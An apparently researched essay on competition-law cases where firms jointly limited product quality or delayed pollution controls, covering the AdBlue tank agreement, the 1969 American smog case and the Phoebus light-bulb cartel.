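The consumers argued that the agreement was illegal per se, because agreeing to reduce quality is equivalent to agreeing to reduce output. Breyer had endorsed this logic in 2019, but he doubted that the agreement necessarily reduced quality. The plaintiffs themselves had acknowledged that injecting less AdBlue reduced clogging in the engine and that smaller tanks left more room for other features. They also alleged that these benefits came with higher NOx emissions, but Breyer concluded that such a trade-off was not obviously bad for buyers. He compared the agreement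 to joint technical standards, which courts don't condemn without examining their effects.

The carmakers could have fitted small tanks without an agreement, but American courts consider that objection only at the last step of the rule of reason, and these plaintiffs didn't get past the first.

That step required them to define a market that included the products buyers would treat as substitutes. The consumers had referred to German diesel vehicles, but they also claimed that competition from Japanese hybrids had driven the carmakers to collude. The dealers proposed German luxury cars, and Breyer replied that someone looking at a Mercedes might well consider a Tesla. The dealers' fallback, all luxury cars, was more plausible, but they estimated the German share at about 50%, and courts generally want at least 65% before they infer market power. Direct evidence of harm might have made up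 for these gaps, but the dealers had pointed to none.

Breyer gave the plaintiffs 45 days to amend their complaints. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the dealers' case on 26 October 2021 (*In re German Automotive Manufacturers Antitrust Litigation*). By then the carmakers had admitted liability in Brussels. The judges said that the dealers had not explained how breaches of European law, involving cars sold in Europe, made their claims about American cars plausible. The Sherman Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects American commerce, and the judges saw no well-pleaded facts suggesting that the conduct in Europe had done so.

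The appeal ruling covers the "no arms race", steel and electric car claims, but does not decide whether the AdBlue agreement was illegal on its own. It is unpublished, so later courts don't have to follow it. The most detailed American treatment of the AdBlue theory is therefore trial judge Breyer's view of two complaints. He did not find the agreement lawful, and a plaintiff with a better market definition could make the same argument again.

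### The Korean fines

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced its decision on 9 February 2023. KED Global's *S.Korea to fine German carmakers for alleged R&D collusion* gives fines of 20.7 billion won for Mercedes-Benz, 15.7 billion for BMW and 6 billion for Audi. The total was about 42.3 billion won (roughly $33.5 million), a small fraction of the European fines. Volkswagen took part but paid no fine because it had no relevant revenue, Rappler (2023) reported. According to Lee, in *Fair Trade Commission imposes 40 billion KRW fine on Mercedes-Benz, BMW*, the KFTC had never before punished firms for colluding over research and development. The commission also issued corrective orders.

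The KFTC's case centred on the software that controls the exhaust-cleaning system. Daum's *German carmakers fined over emissions collusion* describes a 2006 meeting in Stuttgart where the carmakers agreed to adopt a "dual-mode" system. The software removed only as much NOx as Korean rules required, and so used less urea solution. The KFTC concluded that this had blocked the development and production of cleaner diesel cars, according to Aju Daily.

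The European Commission had treated software more leniently than the Korean authority did, tolerating a joint dosing platform because each manufacturer still set its own dose. The two positions are consistent if the Korean case concerned software that itself lowered the dose. But the authorities may also have weighed similar evidence differently.

The KFTC's theory of harm was otherwise close to the Commission's, and both authorities were protecting buyers' chance to choose a cleaner car. The KFTC said it was recognising "eco-friendliness as a key parameter of competition", alongside price and quantity. Immunity mattered in Korea too. Mercedes-Benz received the largest fine but said it would not have to pay, because it had cooperated fully, and it pointed to the outcome in Europe.

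In 2020 Korea's environment ministry fined Mercedes-Benz Korea 64.2 billion won for illegally manipulating emissions, in part by reducing the use of urea solution after a certain driving time. The fine was about one and a half times the total of the cartel fines. The Seoul High Court upheld it in full in January 2025, as reported in Asia Economy's *"Emission Manipulation" Mercedes-Benz Korea Loses Appeal in Fine Cancellation Lawsuit*. The ruling concerned what one company did to its own cars, so it does not support the KFTC's view of the agreement.

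### Why carmakers would undersize their tanks together

In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what the carmakers would have done without their agreement, which neither the European Commission nor Breyer had to do. They used sales, prices and features of new cars from 2007 to 2018 in seven countries that make up 90% of the European market. They added AdBlue tank and boot sizes from ADAC, a German motoring association, and about a thousand on-road pollution tests by the company Emissions Analytics.

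The European limit at the time, Euro 6, was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. In the road tests, diesel cars with AdBlue systems emitted three times that amount on average, and nearly three quarters of the tested models exceeded the limit. Those models could still be sold because the official test took place in a laboratory.

Carmakers wanted an AdBlue tank to last a year, until the next service. A car that drives 20,000 kilometres a year and burns 5 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres uses 1,000 litres of diesel. Engineering studies suggest that it needs about 3% as much AdBlue as diesel to meet the emissions limit on the road, so its tank should hold about 30 litres. The average tank in the data held about 16 litres, which is well above the sizes the carmakers once discussed but only about half the size needed on these figures.

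Alé-Chilet and colleagues believe that the carmakers were jointly doing worse than the law required, at least on the road, whereas in the European Commission's account they agreed not to do better than it required. The researchers found no evidence of an explicit agreement to break the rules, but they argue that the carmakers knew what small tanks implied, citing a 2011 internal report that predicted Euro 6 would raise AdBlue consumption by 50%.

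It isn't obvious why the carmakers would need an agreement to break the rules. Each extra litre of tank capacity costs about €42 and takes up boot space, and the economists found no clear sign that buyers would pay more for a bigger tank. Managers reportedly liked small tanks because they were light and cheap and left room for golf bags. A carmaker with small tanks would therefore win customers from rivals with large ones, so each should want its rivals' tanks to be as large as possible.

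The economists argue that a firm expects a smaller penalty when its rivals break the rules too. The following invented numbers show how that could work for one carmaker.

| | Profit before penalties | Expected penalty | Profit after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every carmaker fits large tanks | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only this carmaker fits small tanks | 110 | 15 | 95 |
| Every carmaker fits small tanks | 104 | 2 | 102 |

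The carmaker won't fit small tanks alone, because it would end up with 95 instead of 100. It will do so if the others join in, because it then gets 102. With these profits, the expected penalty must be at least 10 for a lone violator (otherwise it would not need the others) and at most 4 for a joint violator (otherwise it would not join). The agreement must therefore reduce the expected penalty by at least 6, which is the difference between the profit from violating alone and the profit from violating together. The general condition has the same form:

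penalty alone − penalty together ≥ profit alone − profit together

If the carmaker also fears a cartel fine, the reduction has to cover that too. In the example, an expected cartel fine of more than 2 would make it keep the large tanks. Competition law can thus help enforce a pollution rule that environmental authorities enforce badly.

Penalties might be lower when companies break the rules together, for several reasons. A car with a tiny tank looks suspicious next to rivals with big ones, but not if all the tanks are small. Companies that are also breaking the rules are unlikely to report a rival. They would otherwise have a motive to, since by the economists' estimate a lone violator would take 25% to 47% of its extra profit from the other two companies. A shared scandal also does less damage to each company, because customers have fewer untainted brands to turn to. In a simulation, sharing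 the blame reduced the damage to reputation by 22% for Daimler, 26% for BMW and 43% for Volkswagen. Governments may also hesitate to punish an entire industry, particularly one that employs 11% of Germany's manufacturing workers. With only one cartel to study, the economists could not tell which of these reasons mattered most.

In the economists' model, a bigger AdBlue tank drives customers away, and a carmaker fits one only because it fears the regulator. The carmakers' agreement therefore differs from a pact to withhold an improvement that would attract customers.

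### Who gained and who lost

The economists built two counterfactuals to estimate the agreement's effects. The first used carmakers outside the group, which chose their tank sizes independently. Such a firm should keep enlarging its tanks until another litre costs it more in lost profit than it saves in expected penalties, so its choices indicate how seriously it takes the risk of being caught. The economists applied the same relationship to BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, and concluded that without the agreement the whole industry would have met the limit on the road.

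The second, more cautious scenario assumes only that the three companies would have matched the typical AdBlue dose of the others, with tanks about 5 litres larger. For each scenario, the economists recalculated production costs, boot space, prices and sales, and compared the results with what actually happened.

| Effect of the agreement, 2007 to 2018 | If the three would have matched other carmakers | If the whole industry would have complied |
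|---|---|---|
| Profits of BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen | +€0.20 billion | +€0.41 billion |
| Profits of other carmakers | −€0.11 billion | −€0.07 billion |
| Car buyers | +€0.52 billion | +€1.97 billion |
| Health damage from NOx | −€2.18 billion | −€7.89 billion |
| Net effect | −€1.57 billion | −€5.57 billion |

The health damage in the last column comes from 111,000 tonnes of extra NOx, valued at about €71 per kilogram. It includes only deaths and illness from the fine particles that NOx helps form, not ozone or crop damage. The final version of the study, which Alé-Chilet and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in January 2026, keeps the same range for the net loss.

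The larger estimate is doubtful because it infers that everyone would have complied from the behaviour of carmakers outside the group, which sold far fewer cars with AdBlue tanks and whose cars often broke the limit too. Even the smaller estimate may be too high. It is based on raising the three companies' median dose from 1.5% to 2.1% of the diesel burned, an increase of 40%, but in a regression in the same study their doses were on average only 8% below those of other carmakers.

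The finding that the agreement harmed society overall is more secure than the estimate of how much. In both scenarios, the combined gains of carmakers and buyers are less than a third of the health damage, so the agreement could have been a net benefit only if the economists overvalued that damage more than threefold. If the carmakers would have chosen the same tanks anyway, the agreement had no effect.

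There is decent evidence that the three companies could have built cleaner cars. When Europe replaced its old laboratory test with stricter procedures, they raised their AdBlue doses, and their cars' average emissions fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times. The drop also followed the Volkswagen scandal, so the new tests may not be its only cause.

According to these estimates, buyers gained about €332 for each car with an AdBlue tank, compared with full compliance, from extra boot space and lower production costs. The losses fell on people who breathed the air, most of whom had no part in the sale. Buyers were also exposed to the pollution, but each bore only a tiny share of the damage from their own car.

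This is a problem for the American plaintiffs, who sued as customers. Breyer speculated that the carmakers might have chosen a standard that was good for consumers, and the European estimates suggest that he could have been right. A better market definition might have got the case past a motion to dismiss, but the carmakers could then have argued at trial that their customers had benefited. American courts ask whether a restraint harmed consumers in the relevant market, so in a case about the market for diesel cars they would not count harm to a pedestrian with asthma.

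The study also casts some doubt on the European and Korean theory that buyers lost the chance to choose a cleaner car. If hardly anyone would have paid more for a bigger AdBlue tank, the lost choice was worth little to buyers. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that some buyers cared, and most probably didn't know how big the tank was. They might have cared more if a manufacturer had advertised an unusually clean diesel.

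BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million in European fines, more than twice the highest estimate of what all three companies gained but far below the estimated damage to health. Deterrence depends on the penalty that the carmakers expected when they made the agreement. Alé-Chilet and colleagues calculate that the agreement was worthwhile for the carmakers as long as they expected to pay less than 7% to 11% of the harm they did to everyone else. They suspect that the carmakers expected no cartel fine, because their engineers kept written records of the coordination.

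The estimates would also matter in any claim for damages based on the European decision. EU law presumes that cartels cause harm, but defendants can rebut that presumption, and the carmakers could point to the extra boot space and the lower costs. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019, in a case about a cartel of lift makers, that a claimant need not have bought or sold anything in the affected market. But a person suing over lung disease would still have to show that it came from the extra NOx this agreement caused and not from other traffic.

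## The American smog case, 1969

On 10 January 1969, half a century before the European decision on AdBlue, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It accused them of agreeing on when to clean up their cars and conspiring not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, or in buying patents on such equipment from outsiders. The government sought an order against such conduct in future but no damages, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled within the year, without a trial.

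Much of the evidence is public because Representative Phillip Burton of California obtained a confidential Justice Department memo and had it printed in the Congressional Record in 1971. A grand jury had investigated the companies for eighteen months, and department lawyers had written the memo to recommend criminal charges. The department chose a civil suit instead. The memo gives only the prosecutors' side, but it quotes the companies' minutes and letters at length, and the lawyers admitted where their evidence fell short.

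### The patent-sharing agreement

People first noticed the problem in Los Angeles, where mountains and a layer of warm air trap fumes. In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit produced artificial smog by shining ultraviolet light on gasoline vapour, ozone and nitrogen oxides, which pointed to cars as a major source. Experts estimated that about a quarter of a car's pollutants leaked from the crankcase (the housing below the cylinders), 15% to 25% evaporated from the fuel tank and carburettor, and the rest came out of the exhaust.

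The carmakers assigned the problem to their association, and in 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement, renewed in 1960 and 1965. Each company let the others use its pollution-control patents without royalties and shared its technical data. If one company bought a patent for more than $300, any other that wanted to use it had to pay a share of the cost. If one company licensed a patent from an outsider, the others could use it at the same royalty rate.

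The last of these terms troubled the grand jury. If an inventor agreed to a royalty of 10 cents per device with one carmaker, every other carmaker could have the device for 10 cents, so the inventor could never bargain for 11. William Scherer, who managed the association's patent department, agreed that the first royalty became a ceiling, but said the inventor would also sell many more devices. Until 1957 the companies also had to pass outsiders' ideas to a joint committee. They dropped that rule on legal advice, but the government's lawyers believed the practice had continued.

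Companies often share patents lawfully. Manuel Real, the judge who later handled private suits over the same conduct, wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself. The government's case depended on how the companies had used it.

Being first with a smog device would not have won a carmaker many ordinary customers. A Los Angeles County official recalled a Detroit executive who asked whether a device would sell more cars and lost interest on hearing that it wouldn't. Plaintiffs in the private suits suggested two reasons for a pact, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). The companies allegedly feared that the first to perfect a device would win exclusive government contracts, and that a working device would lead to laws requiring all carmakers to fit one. The second fear was realistic.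 California law required exhaust controls on new cars within a year after the state certified two devices, so one company's success could raise costs for all of them.

### Agreed dates

According to the memo in the Congressional Record, the companies had understandings that no company would advertise its own solution to smog, that the industry would announce each device jointly, and that every company would install it on the same date. In January 1958 a committee of the companies' engineering chiefs reaffirmed "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any device. Scherer told the grand jury he believed that no company had ever adopted a device on its own.

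These understandings limited when a company could use a technology. A company could still do the research, but it gained nothing over its rivals by finishing first. An agreed date can also hurry slow companies along, and Scherer said that some had installed devices before they felt ready. But a deadline would have been enough to do that, and the carmakers' dates also stopped anyone from starting early.

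The first disputed delay concerned gases that leak past the pistons into the crankcase. In 1959 General Motors found that a valve could feed these gases back into the engine to burn. Military vehicles had used the same kind of valve to keep out dirt since before the Second World War. The cross-licence did not yet cover crankcase devices, so General Motors could have gone ahead alone. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to cover these devices and all fitted the valve to their 1961 models, but only in California. One reason for announcing the plan before testing was complete, according to an American Motors memo from November 1959, was that doing so might slow down regulation of exhaust fumes.

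The companies did not fit the valve nationwide until their 1963 models. Internal letters show that General Motors and Ford could have supplied it for 1962, and American Motors and Studebaker-Packard had been willing to. This one-year delay is the best documented of those in the memo. It might have been longer if Senator Maurine Neuberger had not threatened legislation.

California next demanded an improved system that would catch the remaining crankcase fumes. Chrysler had planned to fit it from the start of its 1964 production, but pulled back in early 1963. A Chrysler manager wrote that the company could not act alone because it had committed to handle the matter with the industry. California required the system from 1 January 1964.

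The most serious allegations concern what the carmakers told California about controls for exhaust, the largest part of the problem. In July 1963 members of the state's pollution board visited Detroit and heard that a solution was probably seven to ten years away. Chrysler already had one, the Cleaner Air Package, which consisted of a valve and adjustments to the carburettor and spark timing. In 1964 it delivered about 1,000 cars with the package to Los Angeles County. Its rivals resented this. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote in February 1964, "I think Chrysler is playing us as suckers."

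On 10 March 1964, the day before the pollution board was to meet, the association announced that its members aimed to meet California's exhaust standard with their 1967 models. At about the same time, Ford's management told its staff to be ready to meet it with the 1966 models. An internal Ford memo in June noted the difference between the two programmes and recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture". By then California had certified four devices made by outside companies, and this certification made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. In August the carmakers told the board that they would equip those models with their own systems.

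The Ford memo is strong evidence that Ford misled the state. The case against General Motors is weaker. The company's system needed an air pump that its engineers developed in a crash programme during 1964, so in March it may have honestly doubted that it could be ready for 1966. John Caplan, a General Motors manager, also said that the industry could meet the earlier date only because California exempted many combinations of engine and transmission. The government's lawyers replied that less than 4% had been exempt.

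The association was also slow to share unfavourable findings. In September 1961 it finished a report on fuel evaporation showing that some cars lost more than twenty times as much fuel vapour as others, but California did not receive the report until March 1965.

But the government's lawyers rejected some of the accusations they investigated. They found too little evidence that the carmakers had agreed to boycott outsiders' devices, since the carmakers' own systems compared well on performance and cost. They also looked into a rumour that General Motors had bought more engine valves from a supplier, TRW, as a reward for slowing work on TRW's own device. General Motors' valve purchases had risen by about 19% in 1960, but car sales had also risen.

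### The defence that sharing sped things up

The carmakers said cooperation would produce cleaner cars sooner. James Zeder, a Chrysler vice president, argued in 1955 that competition was usually the best route to progress, but that companies could solve some problems of public interest faster by sharing knowledge and work. When the government sued, Chrysler told Time that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, which federal officials had encouraged.

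Sharing can help or hurt, depending on whether the law already requires the device. Suppose a device costs 6 to develop and the first company to offer it would earn an extra 10 from governments that want clean cars for their fleets. A company acting alone would gain 4. If it had to license the device for free and wait for its rivals before launching, it would win no extra sales and lose 6, so it would not develop the device. Once a law requires the device, four companies developing it separately would spend 24 in total, and sharing the work could cut that to 6.

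The carmakers did get some of this second benefit. All of them used the General Motors crankcase system without paying royalties, and no company could use a patent to stop the others from reducing their cars' emissions. But they signed the agreement in 1955, years before any law required the equipment, when the agreement's main effect was to remove the reward for going first. The scientific director of General Motors complained in 1959 that the company's smog research was at a "minimal level". Caplan thought the industry could easily refute the charge that it had neglected research, but he found it much harder to rebut the charge that carmakers used their findings only under legislative pressure and public criticism.

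Sharing patents also doesn't explain the joint dates. The crankcase valve was old technology, and the government's lawyers knew of no significant patents on pollution controls when the companies extended their agreement to cover it. Companies can license each other freely and still let each one install a device when it is ready. Few private buyers cared about smog, but competition for one large public customer still led to earlier controls. When Chrysler acted apart from the other companies and sold cleaner cars to Los Angeles County, Ford offered the county cars with exhaust controls for 1965, a year before the law required them.

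It is harder to say how much delay the agreement caused. The evidence supports a delay of about a year for the crankcase valve outside California, while the attempt to put off exhaust controls until 1967 failed. Companies acting alone might also have done little until a law forced them to. Real, who had seen both sides' documents, called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular" but did not decide whether competition would have produced better ones.

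### The consent decree

After eight months of negotiation, the parties agreed on a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial. The court entered the decree on 29 October 1969. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

The decree settled no point of law, because the companies admitted nothing and the judge made no findings. If the government wins an antitrust case at trial, private plaintiffs seeking compensation can use the judgment as initial proof of the violation, which the defendant must then rebut, but they can't use a consent decree this way. Cities, counties and states from California to New York therefore tried to join the case and block the settlement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District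 of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Almost all wanted to claim treble damages, or three times the proven loss. They asked for either a trial or an "asphalt clause", an admission of liability that they could have used in the same way as a trial judgment.

The carmakers refused to settle on those terms. The judge turned the objectors away because their involvement would delay the case, but he ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury evidence so that plaintiffs could ask for it later. In *City of New York v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed his judgment. Burton complained that the settlement also provided no restitution and did not stop the companies from destroying old documents.

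In August 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to relax the decree. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, Judge Curtis (1981) set the agreement aside because the department had not followed the legal procedure, which included explaining the change and inviting public comment. A year later the court approved a looser version of the decree, the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982).

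| Conduct | Under the 1982 version |
|---|---|
| Conspiring to limit the development or sale of pollution controls | Forbidden |
| Agreeing to delay installation or restrict each company's choice of date | Forbidden |
| Agreeing not to make individual statements to regulators | Forbidden |
| Agreeing to restrict publicity about research | Allowed if otherwise lawful, but the company must send the agreement to the Justice Department |
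| Cross-licensing future patents, or jointly valuing outsiders' patents | Same as for publicity |
| Joint research, or joint statements to regulators | Allowed if otherwise lawful |

The carmakers also had to license their older pollution-control patents to anyone who asked, generally without royalties. Even when the government was willing to permit joint research, which Congress later protected by statute, it kept the ban on agreements about when to install pollution controls. The new version of the consent decree expired after five years.

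### Who could sue over the smog

States, cities, farmers and others filed dozens of suits after the government's case, and the courts combined them in Los Angeles. Fifteen states, led by Washington, also asked the Supreme Court to hear their case directly (State of Washington, *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint*, 1970), but the justices declined. The plaintiffs argued that the conspiracy had left the air dirtier than competition would have, damaging public property and crops.

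American law allows treble damages to anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation. Read literally, that could include everyone who had suffered from smog. In June 1973 the Ninth Circuit read it more narrowly, requiring plaintiffs to have lost money in a commercial enterprise. The loss also had to be in the part of the economy where the conspiracy had suppressed competition, which the judges defined as the research, development, manufacture, installation and patenting of pollution controls for cars.

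| Plaintiff | Treble damages | Court order against the carmakers |
|---|---|---|
| States and cities | No, because they had not alleged harm to a commercial enterprise | Could ask |
| Crop farmers | No, because farming lay outside the affected part of the economy | Could ask |
| An inventor or maker of pollution controls who could not sell them | Could sue | Not at issue |

The farmers had a commercial loss, since smog reduced their harvests, but the judges said they were "not even on the firing range". The same day, the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to a suit Chicago aldermen had brought for the city's residents. People who breathed the smog therefore could not claim damages. A company that had failed to sell a smog device could, but it would still have had to prove its case, and the Justice Department's lawyers had found little evidence of a boycott. A claim that the carmakers had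 held down the price of inventions might have been stronger.

The court's concern about unlimited claims was reasonable. One proposed class alone included more than 115,000 farmers, who grew different crops in different conditions. Their claims would have required working out how much of each loss came from the conspiracy and how much from smog that competition would not have prevented. But the rule also excluded the largest harm from the alleged agreement from the damages the carmakers might have to pay. The EU's Court of Justice was more generous to claimants in its 2019 ruling on the lift cartel.

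The plaintiffs could still seek a court order, and they asked for one requiring the carmakers to fit pollution controls to old cars at the companies' expense. They did not offer to prove any specific delay, and they conceded that the companies were by then "competing like crazy". Real assumed that the companies had made some agreement to delay installation, but held that antitrust orders exist to restore competition, which had already returned. He thought the plaintiffs' complaint was really about a public nuisance and that they were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". He dismissed 34 suits.

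The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissals in June 1976. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), the judges relied on the plaintiffs' concession that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense". The judges accepted that a court order may also deprive violators of the benefits of illegal conduct. The plaintiffs could have argued that the carmakers had saved money by selling cars without the devices, and that having to fit them now would take those savings away. But they would then have had to show which devices the agreement had delayed and for how long, an issue they had left out of their case.

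## The light-bulb cartel's limit on lamp life, 1924 to 1939

Most of the world's large light-bulb makers belonged to a cartel known as Phoebus, which decided that a household bulb should last 1,000 hours. The members tested each other's bulbs and fined companies whose bulbs lasted too long. Phoebus is the clearest historical example of an agreed limit on how well a product could perform, whereas the American carmakers' agreement a generation later was about when to install a technology.

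### What the bulb makers agreed

The companies signed their agreement in Zurich in December 1924. The members included Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands, Compagnie des Lampes of France, Tokyo Electric and a group of British firms. The federal judge Phillip Forman set out the agreement's terms in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1949). It covered the world outside the United States and Canada, reserved some countries for a single local manufacturer, gave each company a share of sales elsewhere, and penalised companies that sold more than their share. General Electric, the largest American maker, did not sign, but its overseas subsidiaries did, and it owned stakes in several other members.

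The limit on lamp life came from the agreement's technical terms, which required members to adopt a manufacturers' association's recommendations on standardisation and lamp efficiency. In September 1924, General Electric's negotiator in Europe reported that every manufacturer had also accepted his side's formulae for the "economic life" of lamps, meaning the life that minimises the combined cost of bulbs and electricity for a given amount of light. According to Electronic Design (2014), the cartel had settled by 1925 on 1,000 hours for a household bulb, down from the 1,500 to 2,000 that had been common.

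Bulb makers had an obvious reason to prefer shorter-lived bulbs. A company whose bulbs last twice as long can win customers from its rivals, but if every company follows, the industry sells about half as many replacements. In principle, the makers could have charged double for a bulb that lasted twice as long and saved on manufacturing, but shoppers can't see how long a bulb will last and may not believe the label.

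### Tests, fines and evasion

Most of what people know about how the cartel enforced the limit comes from Markus Krajewski, a media studies professor who read Osram's company files in a Berlin archive. The Paris Review's *Planned Obsolescence* (2014) recounts that Krajewski first came across the cartel in a Thomas Pynchon novel and wondered whether it was real.

The members' factories sent bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland. A 1,000-hour test takes about six weeks of continuous burning, and a laboratory must test many bulbs to find an average because identical bulbs fail at different times. A factory paid a fine if its bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the set life for their type, according to the passages from Krajewski in Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014). Allen (2017) describes a 1929 table of fines in Swiss francs, which rose with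 the number of hours by which a company's bulbs exceeded the upper limit.

Some members found a way around the test. A bulb that runs at 5% below its intended voltage lasts roughly twice as long, though it gives about 15% less light. A company could sell bulbs made for a slightly higher voltage than the local mains supplied. These bulbs would pass a laboratory test at the voltage on the label and then outlast the limit in customers' homes. The cartel noticed because its development department regularly compiled statistics on voltages. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, warned another executive that after "very strenuous efforts" to get away from long-lived lamps, they must not "sink back into the same mire". Any ceiling that depends on one measurement, including those now proposed for AI capability, gives companies a reason to look for conditions the test misses.

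Unlike a modern cartel, Phoebus also didn't need to hide. Cartels were normal in Europe between the wars, and Forman accepted that Philips had broken no Dutch law by joining. The members could therefore write down a scale of fines, pay for a laboratory and take disputes to their own tribunal.

The average life of the members' standard bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34. By then no factory was making bulbs that lasted more than 1,500 hours. At the new average, a household needed about 49% more bulbs for the same hours of light. Enforcement was effective but slow, since the average was still 20% above the target after eight years.

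These figures don't show how long bulbs would have lasted without the cartel. In the United States, which was outside the agreement, General Electric defended a life of only 750 hours for 100-watt bulbs. But this is weak evidence of what competition would have produced, because General Electric, Westinghouse and the smaller companies that General Electric licensed made about 89% of the country's large bulbs between 1927 and 1940.

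### Why a shorter life can save money

An incandescent bulb produces light by heating a tungsten filament. A hotter filament turns more of the electricity into light, but its tungsten evaporates faster, and the bulb fails when the filament wears too thin. With the same materials and design, a manufacturer must therefore choose between a longer life and more light per watt. EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History* notes that the cartel's members defended their limit by saying that their bulbs were brighter and more efficient.

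As a rough rule, halving a bulb's life gives about 10% more light from the same electricity. The table compares two ways to get the same amount of light for 2,000 hours, assuming electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and every bulb costs 10 cents.

| | One 2,000-hour bulb | Two 1,000-hour bulbs, one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 66 watts | 60 watts |
| Electricity used | 132 kWh | 120 kWh |
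| Cost of electricity | $6.60 | $6.00 |
| Cost of bulbs | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Total | $6.70 | $6.20 |

The shorter-lived bulbs save the buyer 50 cents, even though the buyer needs twice as many. The bulb maker also gains from the extra sales, and only the electricity company loses. General Electric made a similar calculation in court, showing that two 750-hour bulbs cost the user less than one 1,500-hour bulb for the same light.

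In this example the second bulb saves 60 cents of electricity, so the shorter life is worthwhile only if a bulb costs less than that. A 60-watt bulb in the United States cost 45 cents in 1922 and 10 cents in 1942, which would leave savings of 15 and 50 cents. But a cartel that controls both price and lifetime can raise the price until the shorter life no longer helps buyers. The long-lived bulb is also cheaper if a factory has to pay someone more than 50 cents to climb a ladder and change a 10-cent bulb.

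The engineering is therefore a good reason to make 1,000-hour bulbs, but a much weaker reason to fine a company for making bulbs with a different lifespan, because buyers' needs differ. General Electric itself designed a night light to last 2,000 hours, since it had to burn all night and did not need to be bright.

The best argument for limiting lamp life is that buyers notice when a bulb burns out but not when it wastes electricity. Without a limit, competition might have pushed manufacturers to sell dim bulbs that lasted for years but cost more to run. Printing the life and light output on the box would have reduced this risk without stopping anyone from selling a long-lived bulb. Large buyers could also set their own terms. Unlike the cartel's limit, the American Bureau of Standards' specifications set a minimum for quality, letting purchasers reject bulbs that failed too early or dimmed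 too much.

The ceiling limited the direction of technical development more than its pace. In January 1935 the British manufacturers' association announced bulbs with a "coiled-coil" filament, which gave much more light for the same current, according to Commercial Motor's *New Lamps for Old* (1935). A better filament can provide a longer life, more light, or some of each, but companies that had to stay near 1,000 hours could use such an improvement only for light.

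### The American judgment of 1949

The US government sued General Electric, Philips and several other companies in 1941 for monopolising the American market for bulbs. It could bring Philips to court because some of the company's officers had fled to the United States from the Nazis. Judge Forman ruled against the companies in 1949. Lamp life was a small part of the case, which also covered patents, sales quotas, glass, bulb-making machinery and imports.

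The government argued that General Electric was powerful enough to make its products worse, and offered three examples. In the first, it claimed the company could have made a 60-watt bulb that gave 24 lumens of light per watt instead of 14. Forman rejected this because the higher figure came from much larger bulbs.

The second example was General Electric's torch bulb. In the 1920s it lasted as long as three batteries, and the company later cut this to two. In 1932 its engineers studied a further cut to one. They expected the bulbs to be 18% to 25% brighter and sales to rise by 60% to 70%. They did not expect sales to double, because about a third of sales replaced bulbs that people had broken or thrown away early. General Electric said its main aim was cheaper light, and that it went back to roughly two batteries after some bulbs failed too soon and annoyed customers. The government replied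 that the company had gone back because a battery maker objected.

The third example was the night light. It fitted the same socket as General Electric's Christmas tree bulb, which was built to last only 500 hours. The company told its sales staff to discourage dealers from using night lights on Christmas trees. It said that night lights were too dim and fragile for the purpose, but it also mentioned in its memo that makers of Christmas lights did not want to lose sales.

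Forman found that profit was General Electric's "paramount concern" in both episodes, but acknowledged that a brighter bulb has a shorter life. He concluded that the company could set the efficiency, and therefore the life, of bulbs for the whole American industry, and he called this power "an attribute of monopoly". He treated the power as evidence of the monopoly and did not treat a short lamp life as an offence in itself.

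He condemned the Phoebus agreement for a different reason. In his view, General Electric had helped create the cartel to keep foreign manufacturers content in their own markets and out of the American one. He did not rule on the 1,000-hour limit. People who cite the judgment as proof that Phoebus shortened the life of household bulbs for profit overstate its findings, since those about profit concern torches and Christmas lights in the United States, which the agreement excluded.

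The remedies also had little to do with lamp life. Time's *Government Lights Out* reported that Forman ordered General Electric to open its lamp patents to the public and ended the defendants' agreements with each other.

### The British report of 1951

Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission considered the cartel's standard more directly in its *Report on the supply of electric lamps* (1951). Members of the Electric Lamp Manufacturers' Association supplied about 60% of the industry's bulbs and agreed on prices, sales quotas and which types of lamp to make. According to The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951), they could also veto lamps that lasted longer than a specified time, so a limit on lamp life outlasted Phoebus, which had collapsed when war broke out in 1939.

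The Commission reasoned that no single lifetime could be right for every consumer, so any standard had to be a compromise. Manufacturers told it that 1,000 hours was the best compromise, and nobody gave it contrary evidence. It therefore dismissed as "misconceived" the allegation that Phoebus had shortened lamp lives to sell more bulbs.

That conclusion deserves some weight, because the trade-off is real and the Commission was willing to criticise the industry on other matters. But the Commission relied heavily on evidence from the manufacturers, and Krajewski did not find the records in Berlin until decades later. The Commission also answered a narrower question than the one that matters for competition. A company's sincere belief that 1,000 hours is the best compromise is not, on its own, a good reason to stop a rival from offering lamps that last 2,000 hours.

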